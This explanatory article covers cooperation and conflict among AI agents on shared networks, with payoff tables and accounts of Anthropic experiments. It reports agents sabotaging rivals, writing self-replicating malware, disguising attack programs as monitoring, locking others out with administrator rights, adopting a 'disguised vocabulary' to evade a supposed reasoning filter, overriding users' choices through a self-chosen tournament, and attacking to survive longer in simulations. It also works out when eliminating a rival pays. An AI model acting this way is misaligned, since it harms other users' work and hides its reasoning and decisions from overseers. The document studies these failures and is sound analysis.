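# Cooperation, defection and bargaining among AI agents with different goals on a shared network

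## What choices does an AI agent have when it shares a network with others?

Researchers studying cooperation and conflict among AI agents look at what happens when AI systems with different goals use the same computers at the same time. An AI agent is an AI system that takes actions over many steps towards a goal. Most current agents consist of a large language model (the type of system behind chatbots) connected to tools. The model reads a file, runs a command, looks at the result and picks the next step, sometimes for hours without a person checking.

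Developers have begun to put many agents on one project. At Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, 16 agents wrote a compiler in one codebase, as the researcher Nicholas Carlini describes in *Building a C compiler with a team of parallel Claudes*. Mike Krieger, who co-leads the company's Labs group, used hundreds of agents to move a codebase from one programming language to another over a weekend, according to Anthropic. In both projects, all the agents had the same goal. Agents that share a system but have conflicting goals face a harder situation, because each must decide how to treat the others.

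### What the agents share, and why their goals clash

A shared network is the set of machines, accounts, files, queues and request limits that several agents use at once. Some of these resources don't run out, such as a manual that any number of agents can read. Others shrink with use. A request limit caps how many calls an account may make to an outside service per minute, so every call by one agent leaves fewer for the rest. Processor time spent on one agent's job is likewise unavailable to the others. Agents can also compete for write access to a codebase. It doesn't run out, but a file can hold only one current version, so whoever writes last replaces what was there. The type of resource affects what deals agents can make. Two agents can split a request limit 60 to 40, but they have no similar compromise when one must write a server program in Rust and the other must write it in TypeScript.

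Agents can use up a shared resource quickly. Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026) describes an experiment in which agents managed job queues on a system with limited bandwidth. When the agents had no way to coordinate, they set up background programs that requested a slot 30 times a second. In one run, the system received 2.4 million job requests and accepted 117, about one in 20,000. Because these figures come from a single run and Anthropic does not report how many jobs an orderly queue would have let through, they illustrate the problem but are a poor measure of its size.

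Agents' goals diverge when they cannot all be fully met, often because the agents work for different people. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (Hammond, Chan et al., 2025) gives the hypothetical example of an assistant that reserves a table at every restaurant in town within minutes, so that its user can decide later and cancel the rest. Other people's assistants then cannot book a table. This happens even though every assistant is working correctly, and making each one more faithful to its user would not fix it.

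Incompatible instructions can have the same effect inside one organisation, as when Anthropic told three Claude agents to rewrite one server program in three different languages and they began to sabotage each other. Training could also give agents different goals. Suppose one developer trains its model mostly to finish quickly and another trains its model mostly to keep code secure. Two agents built on these models could receive identical requests and still try to change the codebase in different ways.

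Goals can also conflict when they are worded identically. Two agents that each aim to win the same prize cannot both succeed. In *Toward a Science of AI Agent Societies*, Lee, Bu and colleagues (2026) propose that an agent has an objective of its own if it can pursue that objective even where it conflicts with other agents or with the system as a whole. By this test, a planner, a programmer and a reviewer in one coding team have different roles but no separate objectives.

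Game theorists call agents of this kind self-interested. Jackson, Leyton-Brown and Shoham explain in their course slides, *Self-Interested Agents and Utility Theory*, that such an agent doesn't necessarily want to harm others or care only about itself. It has its own description of which states of the world it likes, and it acts on that description. An agent whose only goal is to raise money for a hospital is self-interested in this sense. The term doesn't imply that the agent has feelings or wants to survive. An agent may still resist a shutdown, but its goal is enough to explain that, because a stopped agent can't finish its task.

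### Sharing, defecting, bargaining, eliminating

An agent that shares a network with others has roughly four options. It can share, limiting its own use so the others can still work. It can defect, benefiting itself and harming the others by overusing resources or breaking an agreement. It can bargain over who gets what. Or it can eliminate a rival, stopping it or removing its access so that it can no longer act on the network. Tolerating a rival means leaving it running and with access, so an agent that defects still tolerates the agents it harms.

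Defection and elimination are easily confused, but they differ in whether the victim can still respond. A flatmate who eats someone else's dinner has defected, and the victim can still complain, hide their food or take something in return. A flatmate who changes the lock on the front door has eliminated the other from the flat, because someone without a key can do none of this. On a network, an agent that uses up 90% of a shared request limit has defected, and one that deletes the other agent's login has eliminated it.

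Over-use and elimination can have similar effects. Over-use can be so heavy that no other agent gets anything done, as in the flooded job queue, though those agents are still there and can act again once the flood stops. Elimination may also be temporary, because software is easy to copy and the locked-out agent's user can often restore the account or start a new instance.

Bargaining differs from the other three choices because it does not move any resources by itself. The agents either agree to share on certain terms or fail to agree and are left with the remaining options.

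### Payoff tables and the prisoner's dilemma

An agent's best option depends on what the other agents do, and each of them faces the same problem. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Game Theory* compares kicking a rock down a hill with kicking a person down it. The rock's movement depends on its mass and the slope, but the person will try to anticipate the kick, so the kicker should consider the person's response. Game theory is the mathematics of the second situation. For an AI agent, a slow disk is like the rock and another agent is like the person.

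Game theory's basic tool is the payoff table. Suppose agents A and B share a request limit, and each can either keep to its half or flood the service with requests. The table gives the number of jobs each finishes in an hour, with A's number first. The scenario is invented, but the numbers are the usual ones, as in New World Encyclopedia's *Prisoner's Dilemma*.

| | B keeps to its half | B floods |
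|---|---|---|
| **A keeps to its half** | 3, 3 | 0, 5 |
| **A floods** | 5, 0 | 1, 1 |

If B keeps to its half, A finishes 3 jobs by keeping to its own half and 5 by flooding the network. If B floods, A finishes 0 jobs by keeping to its half and 1 by flooding. Flooding is therefore better for A whatever B does, and the same reasoning holds for B. So both flood and finish 1 job each, although each would have finished 3 if both had kept to their halves.

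This is the prisoner's dilemma, which Merrill Flood and Melvin Dresher first discussed at the RAND Corporation in 1950. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prisoner's Dilemma* explains that only the order of the payoffs matters. An agent does best when it alone defects, second best when both cooperate, third best when both defect, and worst when it alone cooperates.

Both agents flooding is a Nash equilibrium, a combination of choices in which no player can do better by changing only its own choice. If both hold back (3, 3), either agent gains by flooding. If only one floods (5, 0), the other gains by flooding too. If both flood (1, 1), an agent that holds back alone drops to zero, so neither changes its choice. A Nash equilibrium is stable, but it is not necessarily good for any of the players.

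The result also depends on the agents having no alternative to the shared service. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a version with a third option, staying out, whose payoff lies between those of mutual defection and mutual cooperation. Suppose either agent could move to a slower service of its own and finish 2 jobs an hour. An agent facing a flooder would then do better by leaving than by flooding back, so mutual flooding would no longer be an equilibrium. Agents that leave finish fewer than the 3 jobs an hour each would finish if both showed restraint, but more than they would if both flooded.

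### The stag hunt

In other situations, an agent has no reason to exploit a cooperative partner and holds back only because it is unsure whether the partner will cooperate. The standard model is the stag hunt, named after two hunters who can catch a stag together or each catch a hare alone. On a network, two agents might choose between building one fast test system, which works only if both contribute, and each setting up a slow one alone.

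| | B joins the common system | B works alone |
|---|---|---|
| **A joins the common system** | 4, 4 | 0, 3 |
| **A works alone** | 3, 0 | 3, 3 |

This game has two Nash equilibria, one in which both agents join and one in which both work alone, and both agents prefer the first. An agent that joins gets 4 if the other joins and 0 if not, while one that works alone always gets 3. Joining is therefore better only if the agent thinks the other is more than 75% likely to join. If it thinks the chance is 50%, it expects only 2 from joining, so two agents that know nothing about each other may well both work alone.

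Letting one agent move first in full view of the other is enough for cooperation in the stag hunt, but not in the prisoner's dilemma. In the stag hunt, once B sees A contribute, B's best reply is to contribute as well. In the prisoner's dilemma, the agent that moves second still does better by flooding, and the first agent can work that out in advance. So the remedy for a failure to cooperate depends on which game the agents face. A visible first step may be enough in the stag hunt (the second table), while the prisoner's dilemma (the first table) calls for some change in the payoffs.

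### Weighing the future

Both tables describe a single encounter, but agents on one network may meet every few seconds for weeks. To compare a gain now with later gains, game theorists use a discount factor, δ (delta), which is the weight between 0 and 1 that an agent gives to the next period's payoff relative to this one's. With δ = 0.9, a job finished next hour counts as 0.9 of a job finished now, and a job finished the hour after that counts as 0.81. Three jobs an hour forever are then worth 3 / (1 − 0.9) = 30 jobs now, compared with 6 if δ = 0.5.

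A discount factor, δ, describes how an agent's choices trade the present against the future, even if nobody wrote that number into the language model. It can also stand for the chance that the agents will meet again. An agent whose task ends in ten minutes has little reason to protect a relationship with its neighbours, however well its developer trained it. Agents can sustain cooperation in the repeated prisoner's dilemma only if δ is high enough, and Hammond and colleagues point to work in which agents that cared more about future rewards cooperated better in repeated dilemmas.

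### Three ways for many agents to fail

Hammond and colleagues divide the failures of multi-agent systems into miscoordination, conflict and collusion. *The AI risk repository* (2024) lists the same three.

Miscoordination is failure among agents that have the same goal. To demonstrate it, Hammond and colleagues trained one model on American driving rules, which require drivers to pull to the right for an emergency vehicle, and another on Indian rules, which require them to pull to the left. The pair failed to clear a path in 31 of 40 simulations, compared with 2 of 40 for two models without this training. Both trained models had the goal of letting the vehicle through, and each followed a sensible rule.

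Conflict is a failure to cooperate among agents whose goals differ but overlap, so that they can gain from each other but also compete. Collusion is cooperation that should not happen, because it harms outsiders or breaks the rules set for the agents. For example, two agents that divide the whole request limit between them and keep a third out are cooperating well, but they harm the third agent's user.

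Agents with different goals on a shared network fall mainly under conflict, and under collusion when some of them join forces, but the fit is imperfect. Hammond and colleagues count as conflict any outcome that could be improved for at least one agent without making another worse off. Mutual flooding qualifies, since both agents could have had 3 instead of 1. The outcome in which A floods and B finishes nothing does not, because A would do worse in every alternative in the table. Similarly, an agent that shuts out its rival quickly, without losing anything itself, may produce no conflict under this definition. The definition covers waste, and eliminating a rival can be efficient for the winner, so the absence of conflict in this sense doesn't mean that every agent survives.

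The three failures may also change in different ways as models improve. Hammond and colleagues expect miscoordination to become less common, since more capable agents are better at communicating and reasoning about one another. They warn that conflict and collusion could get worse, because these failures come from the agents' objectives, which more capable agents are better at pursuing.

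## What have AI agents done when they found rivals on the same system?

In an experiment published in August 2026, Anthropic used three Claude agents and one server program to test, on a small scale, whether conflict among agents gets worse as models improve. Its researchers set up the same conflict many times with older and newer models and recorded how each run ended.

### Three agents and one server

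In each episode, the researchers started three copies of one model. They told one copy to move the program from Python to Rust, another to move it to Go and the third to move it to TypeScript, and told none of them about the others. Each copy had its own virtual machine (a simulated computer running on a real one) and used Claude Code, Anthropic's tool that lets a model write and run software. The server program was on a fourth virtual machine that all three could reach. Anthropic ran 120 episodes for each model and watched each episode for four hours.

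Each agent had administrator rights on the fourth machine, so it could stop the others' programs or close their accounts. The researchers gave the agents no channel to talk to one another, but the agents could leave notes alongside the shared code.

Anthropic sorted the episodes into four outcomes:

| Outcome | How the episode ended | What became of the rivals |
|---|---|---|
| Force | One agent took away the others' access | Eliminated, at least for that episode |
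| Passivity | All but one agent refused to take further part | Kept their access but stopped competing |
| Truce | All the agents agreed on a way out, by standing down or by some other means | Kept or regained their access |
| Not settled | The conflict was still going on when the time ran out | Still fighting |

These labels describe only how each episode ended. If one agent locks out the others, later lets them back in and then agrees on terms with them, the episode counts as a truce.

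With Mythos 5, the most capable of the models, about 118 of 120 episodes (98%) ended in a truce. Most episodes with two older models, Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6, ended by force or never settled. With 120 episodes per model, this gap is much too large to be due to chance. The newer models were also quicker. Opus 4.8, Mythos Preview (a predecessor of Mythos 5) and Mythos 5 mostly reached a settlement of some kind within two hours, while the two older models left dozens of episodes unresolved after four.

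Hyrax's *When Agents Fight* (2026) gives more exact figures for the older models, with 61% of Sonnet 4.6 episodes and 60% of Opus 4.6 episodes ending by force. Hyrax, which sells software that checks AI-written code, doesn't explain where it got these numbers. It also credits a 65% figure about hidden reasoning inconsistently, first to the UK AI Security Institute and later to Anthropic. Still, its figures for force are compatible with Anthropic's description, since they leave nearly 50 episodes per model for the other endings.

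### From interference to lock-out

Early on, agents running on all the models quickly and wrongly assumed, when they ran into interference, that other agents were obstructing them on purpose. Suppose the Rust agent installs its version and later finds a Go version in its place. It sees that its work has gone but can't see the instruction that led the other agent to replace it. It reinstalls the Rust version, and the Go agent then finds its own work gone. Each could conclude that the other is sabotaging it, although both are only doing their jobs.

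The agents soon began sabotaging each other, though nobody had asked them to. They stopped each other's programs, then wrote software to keep doing so automatically, while protecting their own work from the same treatment. Some also disguised what they were doing. One Opus 4.6 agent planned to pass off its Rust program as the TypeScript agent's, and an Opus 4.8 agent made its attack program look like routine system monitoring. Anthropic describes the resulting software as increasingly aggressive, self-replicating malware.

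In many episodes, one agent ended the contest by using its administrator rights to lock the others out of the machine. Anthropic quotes a Mythos Preview agent that was considering this step. The agent noted that it could be "potentially harmful to real colleagues", but weighed that against an endless fight that would leave the service unusable. In the quoted passage, the agent compares a lock-out only with more fighting and does not mention asking a person what to do.

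Other agents became passive and refused to escalate further. If only one agent kept working, it got the server without locking anyone out. Its rivals still had access, but the result for their users was much the same as a lock-out.

In the episodes that ended well, the agents worked out that the others had conflicting instructions and were not hostile. Many then removed their malicious code, apologized in the notes attached to their code changes, explained the conflict and asked a human to step in. One Opus 4.8 agent wrote that its peers had acted with integrity and added, "I behaved badly with the cloaked daemon" (a daemon is a program that runs in the background).

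This discovery changed how each agent explained the others' interference, but their instructions were still incompatible and they had the same powers over each other. That suggests much of the fighting came from the false assumption of hostility, on top of the real conflict over the language. Correcting the assumption could not settle which language the server should use, so some agents had to give up their task or hand the question to someone else.

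### Truces that came after a lock-out

In some episodes with Mythos Preview and Mythos 5, one agent first won by force, then reversed the lock-out and agreed to a truce, so the 98% figure doesn't mean that Mythos 5 agents refrained from attacking each other. Hyrax concludes that the Mythos models "typically" attacked first and cleaned up afterwards. Anthropic makes a slightly weaker claim, that these models "often" locked out the others before resolving the conflict productively, and uses the words "some runs" in its chart caption.

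Anthropic's explanation is that a model's skill at carrying out plans is separate from its readiness to cooperate. A more capable model can take forceful action sooner, so it may control the server before it works out who the other agents are and what they want. Locking the others out might even make a truce easier to reach, because an agent that no longer has to defend its work constantly has time to read what the others left behind and can let them back in at little risk. Anthropic did not test this idea. The same events can also be read less favorably, since the returning agents had to negotiate with one that had just shown it could remove them.

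The evidence on whether conflict gets worse with capability is mixed. The newer models ended their conflicts much better than the older ones did, but the most capable models were able to impose a temporary lock-out faster. Even a temporary lock-out can interrupt a service or destroy work, so counting only truces would miss some of the harm.

Anthropic suspects that two things decide whether agents coordinate. The first is whether a model consistently considers how others see the situation and anticipates their reactions. Anthropic thinks Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6 kept escalating in the name of their instructions because they repeatedly failed to consider the others' goals. The second is whether an agent that can work unsupervised also has the judgment to stop and defer to a human when things are unclear.

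The first suggestion needs refining. The Opus 4.6 agent that planned to disguise its program had thought quite carefully about how its rival would act, since the plan depended on predicting what the rival's monitoring software would leave alone. But it seems not to have been curious about why the rival was there. If that is right, training a model to predict its opponents better would not by itself make it more peaceful, and could make its sabotage more effective. Anthropic's explanation is also an interpretation of finished episodes. To test it, researchers would have to change one thing at a time, for example by telling the agents at the start that others had conflicting instructions.

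### A tournament with a chosen measure

In several Mythos 5 episodes, the agents chose between the languages themselves by holding a tournament that compared how well the program performed in each one. The winner kept the codebase. The Rust agent won, and the Go and TypeScript agents gave up the tasks their users had set. Anthropic reports that they conceded gracefully, and no outside party had to enforce the result.

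In its reasoning about the proposal, the Rust agent called for an objective measure that anyone could verify, and noted that Rust would probably win on such a measure. It described the idea as "self-serving but genuinely principled". In one passage, it also warned against being seen as "metric shopping", or picking whichever measure gives the answer one wants.

The agent's description is fair but incomplete. Performance is a real reason to prefer one version of a server program, and a public test is better than a fight. But a company might also want Go because its programmers already know the language, or TypeScript because the rest of its software uses it, and a performance test ignores both reasons. The Rust agent did much to decide the winner before the tournament began by choosing the measure, and it could then act honestly at every later step. The other agents could also have proposed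 measures, so an agent that is good at spotting a favourable one has an advantage even when everyone keeps to the agreement.

The commentary *The Agents Called a Truce. Why Did the Users Still Lose?* (2026) objects instead that the agents reached an agreement but dropped two of the three users' requests in the process. It argues that the person who gives an agent a job should decide whether the agent has done it, and that the tournament moved that decision from the users to the agents.

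The number of disappointed users is a weak argument against the truce. The three users wanted the same program replaced by versions in three different languages, so at least two requests had to fail. A lock-out also disappoints two users, and a deadlock may disappoint all three.

The complaint about who decides is much stronger. Once the agents understood that their instructions conflicted, they could have told their users, who apparently didn't know. The users might have agreed on Go within five minutes, or called off the project. An agent could also have kept the three versions in separate places and left the choice open. Instead, the tournament made the choice for the users, by a measure that none of them had picked.

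The truces in which the agents stopped and asked a human don't have this problem. Anthropic counts both kinds under the same label, so the 98% figure measures how often the agents made peace, not how often the users kept control. An agent can cooperate with its rivals and still disobey its user. Anthropic acknowledges that the benefits of more autonomous agents come at the expense of oversight and corrigibility, which means an AI system's openness to correction by people.

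### Would other agents behave the same way?

All three agents in every episode were copies of one model, and copies tend to act alike. In another of Anthropic's runs, 18 of 30 agents gave their working copy of a project the same name, and in a repeated prisoner's dilemma the agents all defected at the same time. This similarity could push the turf war results in either direction, because a model inclined to escalate meets two others inclined to escalate, and a model inclined to apologise probably meets two that will accept the apology.

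The 98% truce rate may therefore depend on who the other agents are. The experiment had no mixed groups, such as one Mythos 5 agent with two Sonnet 4.6 agents. In such a group, the Mythos 5 agent might have persuaded the others to stop, locked them out and found that neither could negotiate, or lost its own access while trying to make peace. The outcome would be even less certain with agents from different developers, and Anthropic expects that agents meeting in real use won't all be Claude models.

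The agents' goals also came from instructions, which may have made their conflict easier to resolve. An agent told to use Rust can conclude that the person who instructed it didn't know about the other two agents, and it can ask that person. If the agents' goals differed because of their training, finding the source of the disagreement would not remove it, and a user could not end it by withdrawing a single instruction. The experiment is better evidence about agents given conflicting instructions than about agents whose training gave them conflicting goals.

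Mythos 5 might also have behaved better because it suspected a test. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Fable 5 and Mythos 5, a report on the models' abilities and risks, describes Mythos 5 as somewhat more likely than many recent Claude models to consider that it might be in a test. When researchers altered the model's internal activity to reduce this suspicion, its behaviour did not change dramatically. That is reassuring, but the result comes from other evaluations, not the turf war.

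All of these results come from one company testing its own models. *The Agents Called a Truce* notes that Anthropic published them as a blog post, without a formal paper or code, so outsiders can't easily repeat the work. It also notes that the researchers deliberately gave the agents conflicting tasks and administrator rights, a combination it expects to be rare in normal use. The experiment can therefore show how agents fight and settle once a conflict exists, but not how often such conflicts arise.

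The task may matter too. In a different Anthropic experiment, groups of 10 to 80 agents spent 12 hours building a text-based game in one shared codebase, and Anthropic reports no sabotage. Agents running Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6 did get in each other's way. In the 80-agent runs, they proposed 876 and 980 changes respectively, but few became part of the game, and agents abandoned many that conflicted. Agents running Opus 4.8 and Mythos Preview avoided this problem mostly by keeping to their own files.

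The same two older models that fought to the end over a server did nothing worse than abandon their work when they shared a goal. They also had a forum where they could talk, and they could work on different files instead of all trying to replace the same program. All of these conditions differed from the turf war, so it's impossible to tell which one prevented a fight. The shared goal is the obvious candidate, but an accident at Anthropic shows that agents can also fight without being given conflicting instructions.

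### An accidental fight over shared resources

Before the release of Mythos 5, Anthropic's automated monitoring, which covers most of the work its models do inside the company, found a case in which many agents were stopping one another's programs. This happened during that work, not in a test designed to show how agents treat rivals. Anthropic reported the case in June 2026, two months before it published the turf war experiment, and called it "multiagent turf wars".

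The agents were supposed to solve mathematics problems independently, but a fault in the software that launched them started some in the same directory, where they had to share files, tools and request limits. Many of them began to stop the others and tried to avoid being stopped themselves. They disguised the names of their programs, set up decoys and left software running in the background to shut down duplicates.

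These agents fought even though they could have divided the request limit between them, and one agent's correct answer to a mathematics problem doesn't make another's wrong. An agent that can eliminate others over something they could share is a greater concern for a network operator than one that does so because of directly contradictory orders, since shared limits are far more common.

At least some of the agents also mistakenly thought that a safety filter was scanning their reasoning for forbidden keywords and shutting down their programs when it found one. Other agents were actually responsible for the shutdowns. To get past the supposed filter, the agents switched to what they called a "disguised vocabulary". Agents in the migration experiment had also misread their situation, mistaking conflicting orders for hostile rivals. But disguising the vocabulary creates a further problem, because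 people rely on an agent's written reasoning to find out what it is doing, and the disguise makes that reasoning harder to follow.

The assigned task is enough to explain why the agents resisted being stopped. Anthropic ran an automated review of several hundred thousand records from the training of Mythos 5 and found no sign of unexpected, coherent goals. That fits this explanation, although such a review could miss a goal that rarely affects behaviour.

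The case involved the same model but is consistent with the 98% truce rate. Mythos 5 agents in the experiment also attacked first in some episodes, and the truce rate measures only how episodes ended. The agents in the migration experiment could learn their rivals' goals by reading the code on the server, whereas an agent that blames a filter for its shutdowns has no reason to look for someone to negotiate with.

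Anthropic observed only this one fight and calls such fights very rare. It found attempts to get around restrictions in fewer than 0.01% of the monitored outputs, and describes agents stopping one another as rarer still. But these rates are measured against everything the model did, and most of that work may have involved no rival. The risk of putting two agents on one machine depends on the share of unplanned encounters between agents that turn into fights. A model could fight in half of those encounters and still have a tiny overall rate if it rarely met another agent.

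## When does an agent gain more by eliminating a rival than by tolerating it?

In the accident at Anthropic, agents that could have divided a request limit stopped one another's programs instead. Whether such an attack benefits the attacker depends on what the rival takes and supplies, the attacker's chance of winning, the effort required, and the consequences of failure. Agents may never work these out explicitly, but assigning them numbers shows when eliminating a rival would advance or set back an agent's goal.

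### A worked example

Suppose two agents share a server and each finishes 6 jobs an hour. Either would finish 10 if it had the server to itself, so the rival's presence reduces its output by a net 4 jobs an hour. For example, the rival might reduce the agent's output by 5 jobs an hour by using half the server's capacity, but increase it by 1 by maintaining the shared tools.

An agent that tries to eliminate its rival gives up 5 jobs, once, and succeeds with probability p. If it fails, it loses its own access and finishes no more jobs.

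Tolerating the rival yields 6 jobs every hour, which is worth 6/(1 − δ) in total, where δ is the discount factor. Attacking yields 10 jobs an hour with probability p and none otherwise, so it is worth 10p/(1 − δ) − 5. Attacking is better when

10p − 6 > 5(1 − δ)

The left side is the average hourly gain from attacking, and the right side is the loss from making the attempt, spread over the future. At p = 0.5 the left side is −1, so the agent never gains by attacking. At p = 0.7 it is 1, and the agent gains by attacking only if δ exceeds 0.8.

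| Discount factor (δ) | Tolerate | Attack, p = 0.5 | Attack, p = 0.7 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 12 | 5 | 9 |
| 0.8 | 30 | 20 | 30 |
| 0.9 | 60 | 45 | 65 |

Even a very patient agent needs a better than 60% chance of winning, because it gives up a guaranteed 6 jobs an hour for a chance at 10. An agent whose work ends within the hour (δ = 0) should not attack even if it is sure to win. It would finish only 5 jobs (10 minus the 5 lost to the attempt), compared with 6 if it tolerated the rival.

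These results depend heavily on how bad failure is. Suppose a failed attempt changes nothing, and the attacker goes back to 6 jobs an hour. An attack with an even chance of success is then worthwhile if δ exceeds 0.6, and one with a one-in-ten chance is worthwhile if δ exceeds 0.92. Failures this mild could easily happen on a real network. An agent that tries to delete a rival's login and gets an error message may lose only the effort, unless the rival or the operator notices.

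### Why patience can favour attack

Patience helps agents cooperate in the repeated prisoner's dilemma because an agent can retaliate tomorrow if its rival floods the network today. An eliminated rival can't retaliate, and the longer the future, the longer the winner keeps the extra resources. So a high discount factor δ can protect cooperation when agents can defect but not eliminate each other, and can encourage attack when elimination is possible.

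Garfinkel and Skaperdas (2000), in *Conflict without Misperceptions or Incomplete Information*, show that two sides can go to war without mistakes, missing information or irrationality, the usual explanations, if doing better than the opponent today means doing better tomorrow as well. A side that settles shares what is available now but gives up the chance of a permanent advantage. On this argument, agents that understood each other perfectly, unlike those in Anthropic's server experiment, might still fight.

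Evenly matched agents never attack in the worked example, but they can in the model from *Conflict, settlement, and the shadow of the future* (McBride and Skaperdas, 2014). Neither side in that model can commit to disarming, so both spend on arms in every period while the other exists. This gives each side a reason to attack, because the winner of a fight can stop spending on arms.

Suppose each agent in the server example likewise gives up 2 jobs an hour to guard its files and programs while the rival has access. Tolerating the rival now yields 4 jobs an hour, and a sole survivor still gets 10. An attack with an even chance of success averages 5 an hour, so attacking yields more than tolerating once δ exceeds 0.8. The agents in the server experiment did work to protect their programs, and that effort makes tolerance less attractive even if no attack ever comes.

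McBride and Skaperdas find that the two sides settle only if a fight would destroy more than it would save in future arms spending. A longer future increases the saving but not the destruction. When the sides can choose how much to spend on arms, a longer future also leads them to spend more, which makes peace require even more spending.

They tested this idea on 72 students at the University of California, Los Angeles. The students worked in pairs with a prize of 100 points per round, and each paid a fee of 30 that stood for arms. They could split the prize or have the computer pick a winner at random. The random draw destroyed 30 points in the first round, but the winner got the whole prize, free of fees, in any later rounds. The loser got nothing more. The students knew the chance that each round would be followed by another.

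In the 2009 draft of the paper, McBride and Skaperdas report that students chose the draw 27% of the time when there could be no second round, 63% when the chance of another round was 0.5, and 66% when it was 0.75. Either student could force a draw, so the share of pairs that settled peacefully fell from 51% to 13% and then 8%. The rise from 63% to 66% is small enough to be chance. That fits the theory, because the draw already had the higher expected payoff at 0.5 (55 points against 40), and its advantage grew at 0.75 (155 against 80).

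The experiment shows that people respond to this incentive when someone explains it to them. It is weaker evidence of how often real rivals would attack, because the students made one choice per match and nobody outside the pair could punish them. About a quarter of the students chose the draw even when it lowered their expected payoff from 20 points to 5, so some were gambling or had misunderstood the rules.

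Trying to eliminate a rival may also do more damage when both sides are stronger. In a follow-up study, *The Costs of Conflict*, fights destroy more when the sides are better armed, which makes cooperation more likely in its model. On a network, two agents that set self-copying programs on each other might wreck the server they both want, leaving the winner with far fewer than 10 jobs an hour.

*The Energy Society* (2026) describes a simulation in which every piece of text an agent generates uses up part of its budget, and the agent stops operating when the budget runs out. Under such a budget, even planning a fight would use up some of what the agent was fighting for.

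### Backups and copies

The worked example assumes that an eliminated rival never returns. Suppose instead that the rival's user notices the lock-out and restores the account, and the two agents go back to sharing. With p = 0.7 and δ = 0.9, attacking is then better than tolerating only if the rival stays out for at least 17 hours. If it returns after three hours, attacking is worth about 45 jobs, compared with 60 for tolerating. A returning rival might also retaliate, which brings back the threat of punishment that elimination was supposed to remove.

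Backups can also help the attacker. If its own user would restore it after a failed attempt, it risks much less, as in the case where failure changes nothing. The effect of backups depends on which agents are restored and how fast. If an operator restored every agent within the hour, whoever had won, the attacker would give up 5 jobs for one hour at 10 jobs an hour, which would not be worthwhile however likely it was to win.

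A rival is harder to eliminate when it has copies. If it has three and the attacker has a 70% chance against each, the attacker has only a 34% chance of eliminating all three, well below the 60% it needs. With a 90% chance against each, it eliminates all three 73% of the time. An attack could then still be worthwhile for a very patient agent, with δ above about 0.91 if each attempt lowers its payoff by 5. This agrees with McBride and Skaperdas, who note that their main results hold when a side drops out only after losing several small conflicts.

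That calculation treats the three attempts as independent, but copies on a network often depend on each other or on something they share. If they all use one account, deleting that account could stop them all. Three copies on three machines with separate logins would be much safer.

### Services, outside punishment and limited goals

A rival is safer if it provides something the attacker can't quickly replace. Suppose the rival runs the only test system, and a sole survivor without that system would finish 5 jobs an hour instead of 10. Even a certain victory would then be worse than sharing. But if the winner could rebuild the test system in ten hours, certain victory would again be slightly better than sharing at δ = 0.9, by about 62 jobs to 60. Past help gives no protection in this calculation, because a useful program the rival has already written stays on the server after the rival is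 gone.

An operator outside the fight can also restore the threat of punishment if it sometimes discovers a successful attack at once and permanently removes the attacker. At p = 0.7, a 15% chance of discovery is enough to make attacking unprofitable for any δ. If the attacker is sure to beat its rival, the chance of discovery must be at least 40%.

A one-off fine works less well against patient agents. If an attempt has a 70% chance of success, a fine of 5 jobs per attempt, successful or not, only raises the δ at which it is worth making from 0.8 to 0.9. Losing access hurts a patient agent much more, because it loses all its future work. Other agents could do the punishing instead of an operator, but they would have to form and maintain a coalition.

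The gain from eliminating a rival also depends on the attacker's goal. The worked example assumes that the tenth job each hour is worth as much to the attacker as the first. An agent that needs only 6 jobs an hour already gets them by sharing, so it gains nothing by winning. If it can use up to 8, it needs a better than 75% chance of winning for an attack to be worthwhile. The gain is also limited for an agent with a fixed amount of work. An agent with 60 jobs to do finishes in ten hours by sharing and in six by itself, so a successful attack saves it four hours, but after a failed one it may never finish.

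Agents with limited goals can still fight. The mathematics agents at Anthropic did, even though a problem needs no more computing time once it is solved. An agent with a limited goal may also attack because it fears that a rival will attack first.

### What simulated agents do when resources run short

When resources are scarce, an agent may gain very little by tolerating a rival. In the extreme case, two agents that share will both soon stop functioning, while one that attacks the other will last a little longer. Masumori and Ikegami tested this case in *Do Large Language Model Agents Exhibit a Survival Instinct?* (2025), using a simulation modelled on Sugarscape, a 1996 program in which simple agents compete for food on a grid.

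In one experiment, two agents started side by side with 20 units of energy each and no food. Staying still used 1 unit per step and moving used 2, and an agent that ran out died. An agent could give energy to its neighbour, or kill the neighbour and take its energy. The instructions mentioned no penalty for attacking and no chance of failure, so an agent that cared only about surviving longer would have attacked every time.

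| Model | Attacked, standard prompt | Attacked, told it was a game | Shared, standard prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 83% | 17% | 0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 50% | 50% | 0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 50% | 0% | 0% |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 0% | 0% | 83% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 0% | 0% | 17% |
| GPT-4.1 | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 0% | 0% | 0% |

Five of the eight models never attacked, although all eight faced the same payoffs. In many trials the two agents looked for food together until both died. Some attackers were polite, including one that messaged its victim, "Apologies, but I need energy to survive. Initiating attack."

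Masumori and Ikegami see a survival instinct in these results and conclude that larger models are more aggressive. Their figures give little support to the second claim, since GPT-4.1 and Claude Sonnet 4 never attacked. GPT-4o's attack rate fell from 83% to 17% after one added sentence told it that it was a player in a simulation game. The percentages are all multiples of one sixth, which suggests six trials per condition. If so, the number of attacks fell from five to one, which is a large change, but six trials are too few to rule out chance.

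The setting may also have invited attacks. The standard instructions told agents that they could "attack and kill" others, and the form they filled in at every step had a line for naming a target. Milder wording gave similar results in preliminary tests, but the list of actions still included attack. An agent on a real server has no such list, and the agents in Anthropic's server experiment had to come up with the lock-out themselves. Their behaviour is therefore better evidence of whether agents attack when the option isn't suggested to them.

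In longer runs with plenty of food and up to 60 agents, GPT-4.1-mini agents settled down once they had enough energy and could no longer reproduce, while GPT-4o agents kept exploring. GPT-4o was also one of the models that attacked in these runs, and GPT-4.1-mini was not. This matches the calculation for goals with a limit, but two models are far too few to establish the link.

If scarcity drives elimination, attacks should become more common as resources get tighter. *The Yerkes-Dodson Curve for AI Agents* (Pasichnyk, 2026) varied scarcity in a simulation called the Survival Arena by changing only how much food each agent used per turn. The sixteen agents, all running on Claude 3.5 Sonnet, gathered food on a grid and died if they ran out.

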